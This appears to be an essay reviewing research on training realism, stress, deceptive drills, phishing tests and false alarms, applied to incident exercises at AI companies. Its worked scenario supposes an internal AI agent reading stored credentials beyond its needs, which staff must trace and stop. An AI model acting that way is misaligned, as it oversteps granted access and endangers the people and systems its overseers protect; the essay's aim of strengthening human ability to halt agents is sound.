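Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, found 24 studies that compared lifelike medical simulators with simple ones and measured clinical performance. The studies covered listening to a patient's body with a stethoscope, surgical techniques, and complex tasks such as resuscitation. People who trained on either kind of simulator consistently did better than people who had no training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the lifelike simulators, and the average difference was 1% to 2%. Some medical simulators cost nearly six figures, and their supporters usually point to studies in which people who trained on a simulator did better than people who had no training. Those studies cannot show whether a cheaper model would have worked as well.

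A small study can easily miss a real difference, so the lack of statistical significance alone would prove little. The tiny average difference is more persuasive. But a student using a simple model can still have to tie the knot or lead the resuscitation, so the review supports using less realistic equipment and surroundings, but not removing the task itself.

Virtual-reality (VR) headsets let researchers test the effect of realism more precisely, because they can keep the lesson the same and change only how vividly people see it. In *Effects of Different Types of Virtual Reality Display on Presence and Learning* (2018), Buttussi and Chittaro taught aviation safety procedures with a game on three displays: an ordinary monitor, a headset with a narrow view and a headset with a wide one. The display affected how engaged and how present in the scene people felt, but they learned similar amounts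 on all three, and the gains lasted for at least two weeks. In *Immersive Virtual Reality Training in Industrial Settings* (2024), researchers simulated a factory fire at different levels of immersion, tested people's memory again after three months and found no significant difference overall. *Impacts of immersive 3D videos on students’ surgical learning* reports that students who watched an immersive film about caesarean sections scored slightly lower on a retention test than those who watched an ordinary one, with averages of 16.15 and 17.04 respectively.

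Physical detail can change how people behave during an exercise. Researchers at the University of Nottingham had people escape from a virtual office fire and exposed one group to real heat and the smell of smoke (Safety+Health, *Virtual reality could improve worker safety training, emergency preparedness*). That group felt more urgency and tended to avoid the fire, while people who had only pictures and sound treated the event like a game (GlobalSpec, *Employee safety training is more effective with immersive VR*).

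This is consistent with the other results, because people in a fire use heat and smoke to decide where to go. An engineer dealing with an out-of-control AI agent uses logs, alerts and phone calls to decide what to do. A log with the usual clutter and gaps, unlike a flashing red light, would therefore probably have the same effect as the heater in Nottingham.

### Real tasks and tools

De Fino, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *On the user-based assessments of virtual reality for public safety training*, compared doing a task with watching it. They taught 162 people how to stay safe in a town square during a heat wave and an earthquake. A third played a training game in a headset, a third played it on a PC and a third watched a recording of the game. Afterwards, both groups of players knew more than the people who had watched, and the headset players did about as well as the PC players. The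 same pattern appeared when participants had to pick out hazards and safe places in panoramas of a real Italian square.

The headset made the game feel more realistic, with 91% of its users scoring realism positively, against 68% of PC users. But the players' advantage over the viewers must have come from something that the PC also offered. Players had to choose an answer, learned at once whether it was right and could try again. A polished film about an AI incident therefore gives executives only the least useful part of such training. However, the researchers tested people straight after the session, so they could not tell how long the advantage lasted.

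Muffato, Mazzella di Bosco and colleagues (2026), in *Fire safety training for workers*, also compared practising with watching. They taught 111 students to deal with an office fire, either through narrated slides or by practising in VR, and then tested everyone in VR on a larger fire with an injured person to rescue. Both groups that had practised in VR finished faster and scored higher overall. Part of their lead may have come from already knowing how to use the headset and hand controllers. That knowledge would not help a fire warden in a real fire, but engineers respond to incidents through a particular console, so an exercise should also make them familiar with it.

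VR training seems to have a better record overall than comparisons between displays suggest. Scorgie, Feng and colleagues (2024) pooled earlier studies in *Virtual reality for safety training* and found that VR beat traditional training for learning and retention, although only 36% of the studies in their review had measured long-term retention. Much of that benefit may come from making people act, since traditional training is often a lecture or a manual.

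Two trials of resuscitation training fit this reading. In *Virtual reality versus theoretical training in CPR among adolescents*, teenagers who learned in VR had an average knowledge score of 5.8 a year later, against 4.3 for those who had theory lessons, although the theory group had scored slightly higher just after training. *Efficacy of Virtual Reality Simulation in Teaching Basic Life Support* compared VR with conventional training among 241 students and found similar overall scores after six months. The conventional group was better at placing their hands correctly on the chest, which may be hard to learn with a VR controller.

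Real tools may also help people remember. In *Memory retention of spatial knowledge in fire evacuation- and safety training*, Menzemer, Gwynne and Ronchi (2025) showed people a route through a Danish office building in VR and had them follow it themselves. Each participant took one memory test two, six or twelve weeks later. In the researchers' model of data from 121 people, accuracy fell from about 91% initially to 77% after twelve weeks. No comparison group learned the route by another method, so the study can't show whether VR was better than a guided walk through the building. Participants also didn't have to find the way out in an emergency.

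The participants remembered which way to turn at a given point better than they remembered the order of the points. Menzemer and colleagues take this as a sign of how much context helps recall. Likewise, an engineer might forget the list of steps for isolating a server but know what to do next when they see the right screen. If so, an engineer who rehearsed on a mock-up with different menus would lose that help.

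### Pressure

The usual argument for realistic exercises is that people under stress attend less to the task and more to the threat and their own worries, so a skill learned in calm conditions may fail them. If they practise while anxious, they can learn to keep their attention on the task. Trainers often shorten this to the claim that people under stress fall back on what they practised under stress, and conclude that an exercise should be as frightening as the event.

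Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, tested the argument directly. They randomly divided 27 Dutch police officers into two groups and gave each group four one-hour shooting sessions over four weeks. One group practised against an instructor who occasionally shot back with coloured soap cartridges, which hurt. The other did the same exercises against a mannequin or cardboard targets. Before training, soon after it and four months later, the officers took a test against both a mannequin and an opponent who shot back. One officer from each group missed the last test.

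| Shots on target: calm test / test under fire | Before training | Soon after training | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised under fire | 94% / 79% | 91% / 85% | 90% / 86% |
| Practised without it | 89% / 75% | 88% / 71% | 92% / 88% |

Pressure clearly made the officers less accurate at first, and practice under pressure removed most of that loss. Soon after training, the group that had faced live opponents scored 14 percentage points higher in the test under fire. Four months later, the other group had caught up.

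Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans suspect that the tests themselves had trained the second group, whose members had by then fired 80 shots at an opponent who shot back. If so, a modest amount of practice under pressure may be enough, and a company would not need to make every rehearsal stressful. But this explanation is a guess they made after seeing the result, and each group had only 13 or 14 people.

The design also separates the effect of pressure from the effect of realistic surroundings. Both groups trained in the same lifelike settings at the police academy, including a car, a building and a shopping street, but the second group still dropped 17 points under fire soon after training. The useful part of the training was the prospect of a painful shot, which raised anxiety only to an average of 4.4 on a ten-point scale, so the experiment does not support terrifying people.

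*How to Improve Decision Making and Acting Under Stress* (Voigt and Zinner, 2023) describes a later experiment with a less encouraging result. Trainers taught 84 German officers and recruits to defend themselves against a knife, in four sessions of four hours. One group also trained with a knife that gave electric shocks, supervisors watching, uncertainty about who would attack, and attacks in quick succession. This group rated their stress in training at 65 out of 100, against 43 for the other group. Both groups then faced an attack in a staged domestic dispute, which neither had practised. On a five-point scale of overall performance, the group that trained under stress improved from 2.5 to 3.7, and the other group from 2.3 to 3.7.

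The researchers assigned recruits by class rather than individually, and the analysis of performance covered only about 50 people, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Voigt and Zinner acknowledge that an earlier meta-analysis found benefits from training under pressure in several fields. They suggest that the benefit may shrink when the test differs from the training, or when people have to decide what to do as well as how to do it. An AI incident would differ from the training, and people would have to decide both.

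The officers in the two experiments also had different things to learn. The Dutch officers had carried guns for more than eleven years on average and already shot well in calm conditions, while many of the German participants were learning a new skill. A company could sensibly teach a procedure in calm conditions first and add pressure once people can carry it out, though neither experiment compared that order with another.

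This research also applies to people who work at keyboards, because anxiety affects more than aim. Renden, Landman and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers’ actions*, found that more anxious officers communicated worse during an arrest and used force less proportionately. An incident lead who gives vague instructions, or shuts down ten systems when one would do, makes comparable mistakes. An AI company can create similar pressure without pain by having a senior manager watch, setting a deadline or leaving important facts uncertain.

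If people fall back on what they practised, realistic training can also entrench bad habits. *A Reasonable Officer* tested 122 officers in a highly realistic scenario in which a person with a knife threatened self-harm, and later a bystander suddenly pointed a phone. Some 28% of the officers wrongly shot at least one of the two. Each step up in the level of training was associated with 37% higher odds of shooting the person with the knife. This is a correlation, and officers with more training may have differed in other ways, such as their usual work. Still, if all of a company's exercises end in a shutdown, staff may learn to shut things down, so some scenarios need to end with the systems still running.

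American schools that stage simulated attacks, with someone playing the gunman, have taken the case for realism furthest. The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), a study by an expert committee for the US Department of Education, reviews how drills affect the mental, emotional and behavioural health of students and staff, and how schools can limit the harm. For simulated attacks, that harm includes the risk of frightening participants badly. None of the study's chapters is about whether a simulated attack helps people respond to a real one.

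A school or company therefore cannot cite the National Academies as evidence that simulated attacks improve preparedness, or that they don't. Syracuse's lockdown drills improved without a mock gunman.

### What a tabletop leaves out

Gwynne and colleagues describe an evacuation drill as a model of an emergency, which is only as good as its simplifications. At best, they write, a drill has the same people, staff, equipment and open exits as a real emergency would. A tabletop simplifies far more than a drill. This is fine for finding gaps in a plan, but some of the simplifications remove the problems that make an incident hard.

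Players in a tabletop exercise usually get accurate information from the facilitator, all at the same time. OpenAI's responders in July, however, started with an alert that nothing yet tied to an attack on another company. Finding that connection was the hardest part of their work, and players would skip it if they were given a card announcing the connection.

Players can also guess that a fact matters because the exercise includes it. *How unintentional cues can bias threat assessments* (2021) describes the same flaw in police and military training, in which trainees could recognise hostile targets by scoring rings and bullet holes that harmless targets lacked. Planners can remove the clue by mixing in routine alerts. They can also give players different facts, so that they have to find out what the others know.

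Tabletop exercises also skip over the time that real work takes. When a facilitator says "three hours later", nobody has waited for a log search, handed over to the next shift or grown tired. Players can decide in one minute to replace every access key, without noticing that the work would take until the following evening. Facilitators can address this by running one stretch of the scenario in real time, or by having players write down how long each step would take and checking those guesses later in a drill.

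In a tabletop exercise, everyone the players need is usually in the room, so an engineer can turn to the lawyer in the next chair. In a real incident, those people may be away. The first alert at OpenAI came just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. The facilitator could pick a past date at random, look up who was on call that night, and let only those people speak until someone explains how they would reach the others. Players also always have their tools unless an inject takes them away, but in Meta's 2021 outage the failure also disabled systems that engineers needed for the repair.

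People who have blocked out two hours for an exercise are not also repairing a customer's service or preparing a release, so they give the invented incident their full attention from the first minute. The exercise therefore cannot show whether they would have noticed the alert during normal work. Planners could test this by sending the first inject during an ordinary shift and timing how long it takes for anyone to notice it.

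Software can supply some of what a discussion leaves out. The platform that Vykopal and colleagues used gives players a simulated email account, a browser and a firewall, changes the scenario according to their decisions, and records when they reach each stage. Trainees and instructors reported more engagement and collaboration, but the researchers did not test whether these players later handled an incident better than others. Most of the players were students, so a generic firewall was a reasonable choice, but a company's own staff would learn more from the firewall they use at work.

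### Two versions of one exercise

Suppose a company wants to rehearse this scenario. Late on a Friday, a research team's internal AI agent starts reading stored credentials it does not need. Someone has to find out whose agent it is, cut off its access, and decide whether to stop others like it.

In the theatrical version, twelve senior people sit in a dark room with a countdown clock. A siren sounds, a newsreader on a screen reports a leak, and an actor playing a furious customer calls. The facilitator announces that the agent has taken 300 credentials. After four minutes of discussion, the chief executive orders a stop, and the facilitator says the agents have stopped. The group spends the rest of its two hours on a public statement.

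In the plain version, engineers set up a harmless test agent and a store of dummy credentials with the same access rules as real ones. An alert marked as an exercise appears on the usual security dashboard while the on-call engineer is doing normal work. The engineer has to use the real contact list and can do only what their own account allows. An observer records the times.

| Step in the plain version | Minutes | What the observer notes |
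|---|---|---|
| Notice and open the alert | 6 | The engineer was busy with another fault |
| Find out who runs the agent | 19 | The contact list names someone who has changed teams |
| Reach a person who can approve the stop | 24 | The engineer's account cannot stop research jobs |
| Cut off the agent's access | 3 | The step works |

Stopping the agent takes 52 minutes, 43 of them spent finding people. If a correct list and standing permission for the engineer on call cut those 43 minutes to five, the next run would take 14. The theatrical version would have hidden the entire delay, and the twelve leaders might have left believing their company could stop an agent in four minutes.

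In the theatrical version, the leaders find out whether they agree on when to stop research, and their spokesperson practises answering hostile questions, which the plain version does not cover. The leaders would learn nearly as much about whether they agree in a lit room without the siren. The actor is easier to justify than the siren and the dark room, because dealing with an angry caller is one of the real tasks.

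Once the engineer has done the plain version calmly, the planners could also add some pressure. The test agent might read another dummy credential every minute, with the count visible on the dashboard, while the head of security listens to the call. The engineer would still know that stopping a test agent harms nobody. To recreate some of the reluctance an engineer would feel about stopping a real agent, the planners could have a respected researcher play the agent's owner, insist that the experiment is nearly finished, and ask for one more hour.

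## Surprise, deception and harm to participants

Planners could recreate more of an engineer's reluctance to stop an AI agent by letting the engineer believe that the agent is real. This would be deceptive, because they would be leading the engineer to believe in a false emergency. In a no-notice exercise, planners hide only the timing. They might send the alert without warning at three in the morning, but they would state in its first line that it is an exercise.

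News reports often use "unannounced" both for unexpected drills that are clearly labelled as drills and for drills that participants are not told are drills. The difference matters because in the worst cases on record, people thought they were about to be killed. They would not have thought so if the drill had been clearly labelled, even if it was unexpected.

### What an expert committee concluded about school drills

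In 2023, Congress requested the National Academies' study of active-shooter drills. A committee of 14 experts, in fields such as child psychiatry, criminology and school administration, also heard from students, parents, teachers and school nurses. It advised on how to reduce harm from the drills, which 95% of American public schools already hold. Congress did not ask whether the drills protect anyone in a shooting, and the committee did not consider whether schools should abandon them.

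The committee found only about two dozen studies of these effects, and the National Academies summary describes the evidence as "limited and mixed". Only one study, Zhe and Nickerson (2007), had a control group. It randomly assigned 74 children to either a short lesson and a drill or a comparison group, and found no difference in anxiety afterwards. With so few children, it could have detected only a fairly large effect. More than a third of the studies came from one team in central New York. Across the research, the share of students who reacted negatively ranged from 10% to 65%, probably because researchers asked different questions about different drills. Many also did not record what the drill had involved.

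The committee sorted practices into three groups by their likely effect on mental health. The practices least likely to do harm include talking through a procedure, rehearsing fixed steps such as locking a door, announcing clearly that a drill is under way, and discussing it afterwards. The committee advised caution with drills that teach people to choose between several responses, such as fleeing, hiding and fighting back. It ruled out simulated attacks that involve students, intense effects such as blanks and fake blood, and any attempt to make students or staff believe an attack is real. It also advised schools not to force all staff to take part in simulations, and urged states to prohibit intense effects and deception.

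No experiment directly supports these prohibitions because, as the National Academies acknowledge, nobody has compared people's reactions to different types of active-shooter drill. The committee relied on professional consensus, research suggesting that people learn poorly when very distressed, and participants' accounts. This evidence is enough to justify a ban in schools, where children must attend and nobody has shown that frightening them improves their response. It is weaker guidance for a company, because the committee deliberately left out studies of hospitals and other workplaces.

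### Social media posts and student surveys

The most alarming evidence comes from social media. ElSherief and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers from a gun violence prevention group for the dates of recent drills, then collected about 27 million Twitter and Reddit posts linked to 114 schools in 33 states. Software classified the posts from the 90 days before and the 90 days after each drill. The share with signs of stress or anxiety rose from 28% to 40%, a relative increase of 42%, and the share with signs of depression had a relative increase of 39%.

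Everytown, a group that campaigns against gun violence, noted in *Impacts of Active Shooter Drills in Schools* (2020) that the method is unobtrusive. Nobody was filling in a form for a researcher who might hope for a particular answer. ElSherief and colleagues also tried to rule out other causes. Posts from other places over the same dates showed almost no change in stress or anxiety. When they left out schools in states that had suffered a mass shooting during the period, the increase was still 30%.

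It is less clear whose feelings ElSherief and colleagues measured. The posts came from people who followed a school's account, lived in its district or wrote in a related online community, so many writers may never have taken part in a drill. The National Academies also warn that schools chosen through campaigners may be unusual. Parents are probably more likely to remember the date of a drill that upset their child, which would overrepresent bad drills in the sample. Some of the changes, such as words about work becoming about twice as common, are also hard to attribute to a drill. ElSherief and colleagues published no comparison between drills with and without a simulated attack, so their results cannot show whether a quiet lockdown has the same effect as a drill in which a man fires blanks.

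Surveys of students have found milder effects. Schildkraut and Nickerson (2022) surveyed about 10,000 students in grades 6 to 12 before and after two lockdown drills, which used the same approach that improved performance in Syracuse. Afterwards, the students were more confident that they knew what to do, were less afraid of being harmed, and thought a shooting at their school was less likely. But they also felt less safe at school and more often reported staying home or avoiding classes out of fear.

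Students could be less afraid and yet feel less safe because the survey asked about the fear of being harmed separately from safety in particular places, such as classrooms and hallways. A drill that teaches students to get out of the hallway might make them calmer about an attack and warier of the hallway. This is only a guess, and any small change in the survey results is hard to interpret. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each student's answers from before and after the drills, and partly different groups of students filled in the two questionnaires.

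Other surveys by the same team gave mixed results. Nickerson and Schildkraut (2024) found slightly less anxiety after a drill at a rural high school. In another survey, after a drill, about 300 high school students thought they were more likely to become victims, but their fear did not change. The New York surveys are probably the better guide to how a calm lockdown drill affects most students. The social media study suggests that some distress may last longer than a questionnaire soon after the drill can show.

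Adults seem to react less strongly to ordinary drills. The National Academies describe a national RAND survey of 1,020 teachers in which 69% said that drills made no difference to how safe they felt at school, 20% felt safer and 12% felt less safe. Only 6% reported the sound of gunfire in their drills, 5% reported blanks and 1% reported fake blood. The survey is therefore somewhat reassuring about ordinary drills but provides almost no information about intense ones.

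Several studies suggest that much of the fear comes from not knowing whether the danger is real. In a text-message poll of 815 people aged 14 to 24, about half said that drills had made them feel unsafe or scared, and one explained that "we thought they were real". Riggs and colleagues (2023) surveyed 108 young people at a hospital emergency department. Those who felt anxious about drills were more likely to have been through one without knowing it was a drill. This is a correlation based on memories of the previous two years, and anxious young people may be more likely to remember such a drill, or to doubt an announcement that it was only a drill.

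An announcement calms people only if they trust it. One fifth-grader told a reporter that her school usually announces drills over the loudspeaker, but "they might be lying just to make sure you're not going to panic". Nothing suggests that her school had lied to her. A school or company that lies about an emergency gives everyone a reason to doubt its announcements, so even the drills it announces truthfully may become more frightening.

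### Adults who were hurt or deceived

On 4 January 2019, teachers at Meadowlawn Elementary School in Monticello, Indiana, arrived for a training day. Officers from the county sheriff's department took them into a room four at a time, told them to crouch, and shot them with plastic pellets. The shots raised welts and drew blood, according to a statement from the state teachers' association quoted in NBC News' *Indiana teachers hurt by Airsoft guns used in active shooter drill*.

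The two sides disagree about what the teachers knew. Sheriff Bill Brooks said that participation was voluntary and that officers had shown the teachers beforehand what the drill would entail. Nicole Baltes and seven other teachers, who later sued the county and its officers, say in the *Meadowlawn Complaint* that most of them had brought pens and paper, expecting to take notes, and that the officers attacked them without explanation or warning. According to testimony to the state, reported in the Indiana Daily Student's *IU educators respond to active shooter training incident in Monticello, Indiana* (2019), the teachers had volunteered but did not know that anyone would shoot at them.

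The teachers knew that they were at a training session, so the exercise did not deceive them into thinking an emergency was real. If the testimony is right, its main fault was that nobody explained its most important feature to the teachers before they agreed to take part. They also had little to learn from it. Brooks said the training was meant "to show what happens if you don't act", but teachers who crouch on an officer's orders have no action to practise. The Dutch police officers who trained against painful soap cartridges, by contrast, were learning to shoot back accurately.

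On the morning of 21 December 2022, the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children near Detroit, held a surprise active-shooter drill. A voice on the paging system announced that two men were in the building, firing automatic weapons. According to two lawsuits described in Michigan Public's *Parents and employees sue after surprise active-shooter drill* (2023), staff and children barricaded doors, called 911, sent last messages to relatives and armed themselves with hot coffee, brushes and combs. One employee, whose great-nephew had been injured in a shooting at a Michigan high school, had a panic attack.

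The police apparently did not know about the drill either. Newsday reported that dozens of officers arrived with body armour and high-powered weapons and captured two unarmed people whom the organisers had told to pose as gunmen. An officer could easily have shot one of them.

The state health department later agreed to pay $13 million. Each of 50 children was to receive about $60,000, and 90 staff members were to receive an average of more than $50,000, depending on their trauma assessment scores. *Michigan HHS to pay $13M after unannounced shooter drill at psych hospital*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the department did not admit wrongdoing. It also reports employees' claims that colleagues had suffered anxiety and lost sleep, and that some had left their jobs.

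The staff responded quickly and tried to protect the children. But an honestly announced drill could also have shown whether the doors locked, whether the message reached every ward and whether staff knew where to take the children. The lie added some information about how people behave when they expect to die, but it made 50 psychiatric patients believe they were about to die.

A charity in Omaha, Nebraska, also wanted to test its workers and paid a man named John Channels $2,500 to do so, KIOS reported in *Arrest Follows Active Shooter Drill Gone Wrong* (2022). He fired blanks from a handgun and staged victims smeared with fake blood, and the employees panicked. He later pleaded no contest to four counts of making a terroristic threat, according to Newsday.

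These cases became known because they went badly enough to reach a court. They show how severe the harm from a deceptive drill can be, but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the deceptive drills that pass without complaint. They are also extreme by the standards of an AI company, where a deceived participant would not usually expect to die. An engineer who falsely believes that a thief is copying model weights may still feel sick with worry about having made a mistake or losing their job.

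### Fake phishing emails

Technology companies already deceive their staff regularly in a small way, through phishing simulations. The security team sends employees an imitation of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords, and anyone who clicks on the link usually sees a short lesson. These simulations provide evidence on whether tricking people at work teaches them anything, but little evidence about trauma, because the deception is brief and the usual penalty is embarrassment.

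*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Sending people to a training page after they clicked on a simulated phishing email did not make them more resistant to later ones, and may have made them more susceptible. One possible reason is that employees who saw the page felt reassured that somebody else was protecting them.

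In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment in which more than 19,500 employees of a large San Diego health system received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Those who got training after a mistake had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than those who got none. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Employees who completed an interactive lesson did better later, but careful people are probably more likely to finish one.

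The content of the phishing email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their email password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. A security team can therefore produce a good or bad score by choosing an easy or difficult email. Even a large drop in the average click rate would not keep criminals out, since a criminal may need only one person to click.

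Matt Linton of Google argued in *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) that companies should replace unannounced phishing tests with announced drills. In his version, the company emails employees to say that this is a drill, explain what a real phishing email might ask for, and ask them to report the message. Linton saw no evidence that the usual tests reduce successful attacks. He also warned that employees who feel tricked come to resent the security team, which depends on them to report suspicious messages.

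His argument is persuasive for training, since an email labelled as a drill gives everyone practice at reporting, including the people who would not have clicked. It is less persuasive for assessment. Lain and colleagues also found that employees' reports were a practical way to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, which they could not have learned from labelled emails.

### What a company loses without deception

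An organisation can choose how much to conceal, and for how long.

| Kind of exercise | What players know | What it can measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in advance | The date, and that it is an exercise | Whether people can carry out the procedure | People prepare specially or clear their diaries |
| No-notice, with a label | That it is an exercise, as soon as it starts | Who is reachable, and how long the steps take during ordinary work | Interruption of urgent work |
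| No-notice, with a label only after the first report | Nothing until somebody reports the signal | Whether anyone notices, and how soon | A player acts on real systems before a controller steps in |
| Deceptive throughout | Nothing until the end | How people behave when they think the stakes are real | Distress, calls to police or customers, and lasting distrust |

An exercise held without advance notice keeps much of the value of surprise, even if it is labelled as an exercise. The National Academies recommend something similar for schools: varying the time of day of drills but announcing each one as it begins. Students who spoke to the committee suggested holding some drills during lunch and between classes, because a shooting may not happen when everyone is in a classroom. An AI company could hold exercises on a weekend, during a shift handover or in the week of a product release.

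The label removes two kinds of information, the first of which is whether anyone would have recognised the emergency. The company can recover most of this by briefly delaying the label. For example, the security team could use a dummy credential from an unusual account and time how long someone takes to report it. A controller would immediately tell that person it was a test, before anyone woke the chief executive or disconnected a customer.

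The exercise is technically deceptive during those minutes, so the people who monitor alerts should have agreed beforehand to occasional tests of this kind. The test requires only their normal work, since they already investigate signals that may turn out to be harmless. A controller must watch the whole exercise, and the dummy credential must not give access to anything real.

Labelling an exercise also hides whether people would be willing to act in a real incident. In a labelled exercise, an executive can order a shutdown without worrying about angry customers, since controllers will keep the service running. A longer deception could test her willingness, but only by letting her act on a false belief. She might call the FBI, warn the board or tell a government agency about a theft that never happened. Even if controllers blocked the shutdown order, they might not stop the call in time.

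A company can also learn about executives' willingness to interrupt a service by looking at how long they took to do so in past incidents, including minor ones. It can promise not to punish reasonable false alarms, so that less depends on one person's courage. Neither measure proves that an executive will overrule a respected researcher when millions of dollars are at stake. The company has to accept some uncertainty, because the test that would reduce it could itself cause an incident.

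### Rules for an AI company

No study has tested rules for protecting AI company staff during exercises. But the rules below take little effort to follow, and each would have prevented or reduced a problem in the cases above.

Every message in an exercise should say that it is an exercise, except during a brief recognition test that the monitoring staff have agreed to. The organisers also need to tell any outsiders who might be drawn in, such as the police, the cloud provider and customer support. At the Hawthorn Center, calling the police beforehand might have kept dozens of armed officers away. However, an intruder who knows the format could label a real attack as an exercise, and staff might ignore it. Players therefore need a separate way to check, such as a phone number for one of the planners, and should treat any alert as real if they cannot confirm the label.

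People also need a warning about the drill's content, and the company can give one without revealing the date. It might announce that some time in the next three months it will rehearse a theft by an employee, and that the exercise will include interviews with staff. This lets people come forward if the subject is painful, as an active-shooter drill was for the Hawthorn employee with an injured relative. At an AI company, the subject might be painful for someone who received threats after a product launch, or for an engineer whose colleagues blamed them for an earlier breach. Planners should also consider who the villain is. If the invented thief is a Chinese engineer, Chinese engineers at the company will have to endure their colleagues' suspicions. The scenario works just as well if the thief has no stated nationality.

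Anyone should be able to step out without giving a reason. Requiring a manager's permission is a poor safeguard, because employees may fear that refusing to take part will make them look weak or unreliable. They should instead be able to tell a planner who has no say in their pay or promotion that they want to stop, and the planners should have a stand-in ready for each role. The National Academies suggest discussion-based activities as an alternative for some students. An engineer who leaves a stressful functional exercise could likewise talk through the same steps later, since they may still have to handle a real alert.

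Organisers should debrief people before they go back to work, explaining what was staged and why, and asking whether anyone thought any part of it was real. In the RAND survey, only about one teacher in ten said their school offered mental health support after drills. A company can at least tell participants, and anyone else who happened to see an alert, whom to contact if they are still upset a week later.

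Managers may not notice who is upset. In the emergency department study by Riggs and colleagues, parents and other caregivers consistently rated young people's anxiety and depression after drills as less severe than the young people did themselves. A short anonymous questionnaire before the exercise, the day after it and a month later would be more reliable than managers' impressions. If each person signs all three with the same private code, the company can track individual changes, which was not possible with the New York surveys. It should look at the worst scores as well as the average, because two badly shaken people in a group of forty will barely change the average.

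## Repeated drills, false alarms and complacency

Frequent practice keeps skills from fading, but it may also make people complacent. Someone who has heard the same alarm in a dozen drills may assume that the next one is also a drill. Managers can become complacent too if a long run of exercises convinces them that the plan would work in a real emergency.

### When the alarm usually means a drill

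The "cry-wolf effect" is a weaker response to an alarm after repeated alarms without real danger. Gwynne and colleagues (2020) warn that people who go through many evacuation drills may come to associate the alarm with a drill, and that at some point more drills could make their response worse.

Suppose a building's alarm sounds for 12 drills and two false alarms a year, and for a real emergency once every ten years. If drills sound the same as real emergencies, people hear an average of 14.1 alarms a year, and the chance that any one of them is real is 0.1 divided by 14.1, or 0.7%. If the organisers clearly mark every drill, only 2.1 unmarked alarms remain a year, and the chance that any one of those is real rises to 4.8%.

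| Drills and false alarms in a year | Alarms that could be real | Chance that such an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 12 unmarked drills, 2 false alarms | 14.1 | 0.7% |
| 4 unmarked drills, 2 false alarms | 6.1 | 1.6% |
| 12 marked drills, 2 false alarms, people miss one mark in ten | 3.3 | 3.0% |
| 12 marked drills, 2 false alarms | 2.1 | 4.8% |
| 12 marked drills, 1 false alarm | 1.1 | 9.1% |

Marking all 12 drills helps much more than cutting them to four. Once the drills are marked, abolishing them would bring no further gain, because people who notice the marks already don't count drills when they judge how likely an alarm is to be real. Only reducing false alarms can then make the alarm more believable.

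Whether 0.7% is too low to act on depends on the cost of responding. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) uses game theory to model an authority that orders evacuations and a person who decides whether to obey. The person should leave if the chance of a real threat is at least *w* / ((1 − *p*) × *d*), where *w* is the cost of leaving, *d* is the cost of being caught in the disaster, and *p* is the chance of suffering that harm despite leaving. In the paper's example, leaving costs $200, being caught in the disaster costs $1.5 million and *p* is 1%, so the threshold is about 0.013%. Because 0.7% is above that threshold, an office worker who reasoned this way would leave even after a year of unmarked drills.

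An engineer at an AI company may need stronger evidence, because shutting down a service is far more expensive than evacuating a building. If a shutdown would cost $50,000 and prevent $5 million of harm in a real theft, it is worth ordering only if the chance of a theft is at least 1%. The engineer would be right to ignore the alarm at 0.7% but not at 4.8%. Unmarked drills could therefore lead even a careful person to do nothing.

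Rigos and colleagues recommend announcing drills and, above all, investing in better detection of threats. The closest thing to a drill in their model is an order that the authority gives even though its own detector shows no threat, and they did not test the model against real evacuations. Gwynne and colleagues cite only two works for the effect, this one and a 1984 book by Breznitz on the psychology of false alarms. In their 2017 article, they found very little research on how the frequency of drills affects evacuees, so the most useful data come from weather warnings.

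### Evidence from weather warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people fare worse where false alarms are more common.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, after adjusting for other factors, expected casualties were higher in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that are hard to adjust for.

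Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done in response. In counties with a higher false-alarm ratio, people were less likely to have taken any protective action. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. These ratings did not predict what people did. The findings fit poorly with the cry-wolf explanation, which assumes that people ignore warnings because they know earlier ones were false. People may learn to discount warnings without being aware of how many were false, or the counties may differ in some other respect.

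Other researchers have found no effect. Trainor and colleagues list earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which false alarms did not seem to change people's behaviour. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to act. Lim and colleagues concluded that concerns about complacency "may be overblown". However, the average false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. The surveys therefore mostly compared people who had received many false alarms with people who had received even more.

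Experiments avoid the problem of differences between places. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that the cry-wolf effect was moderate. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability.

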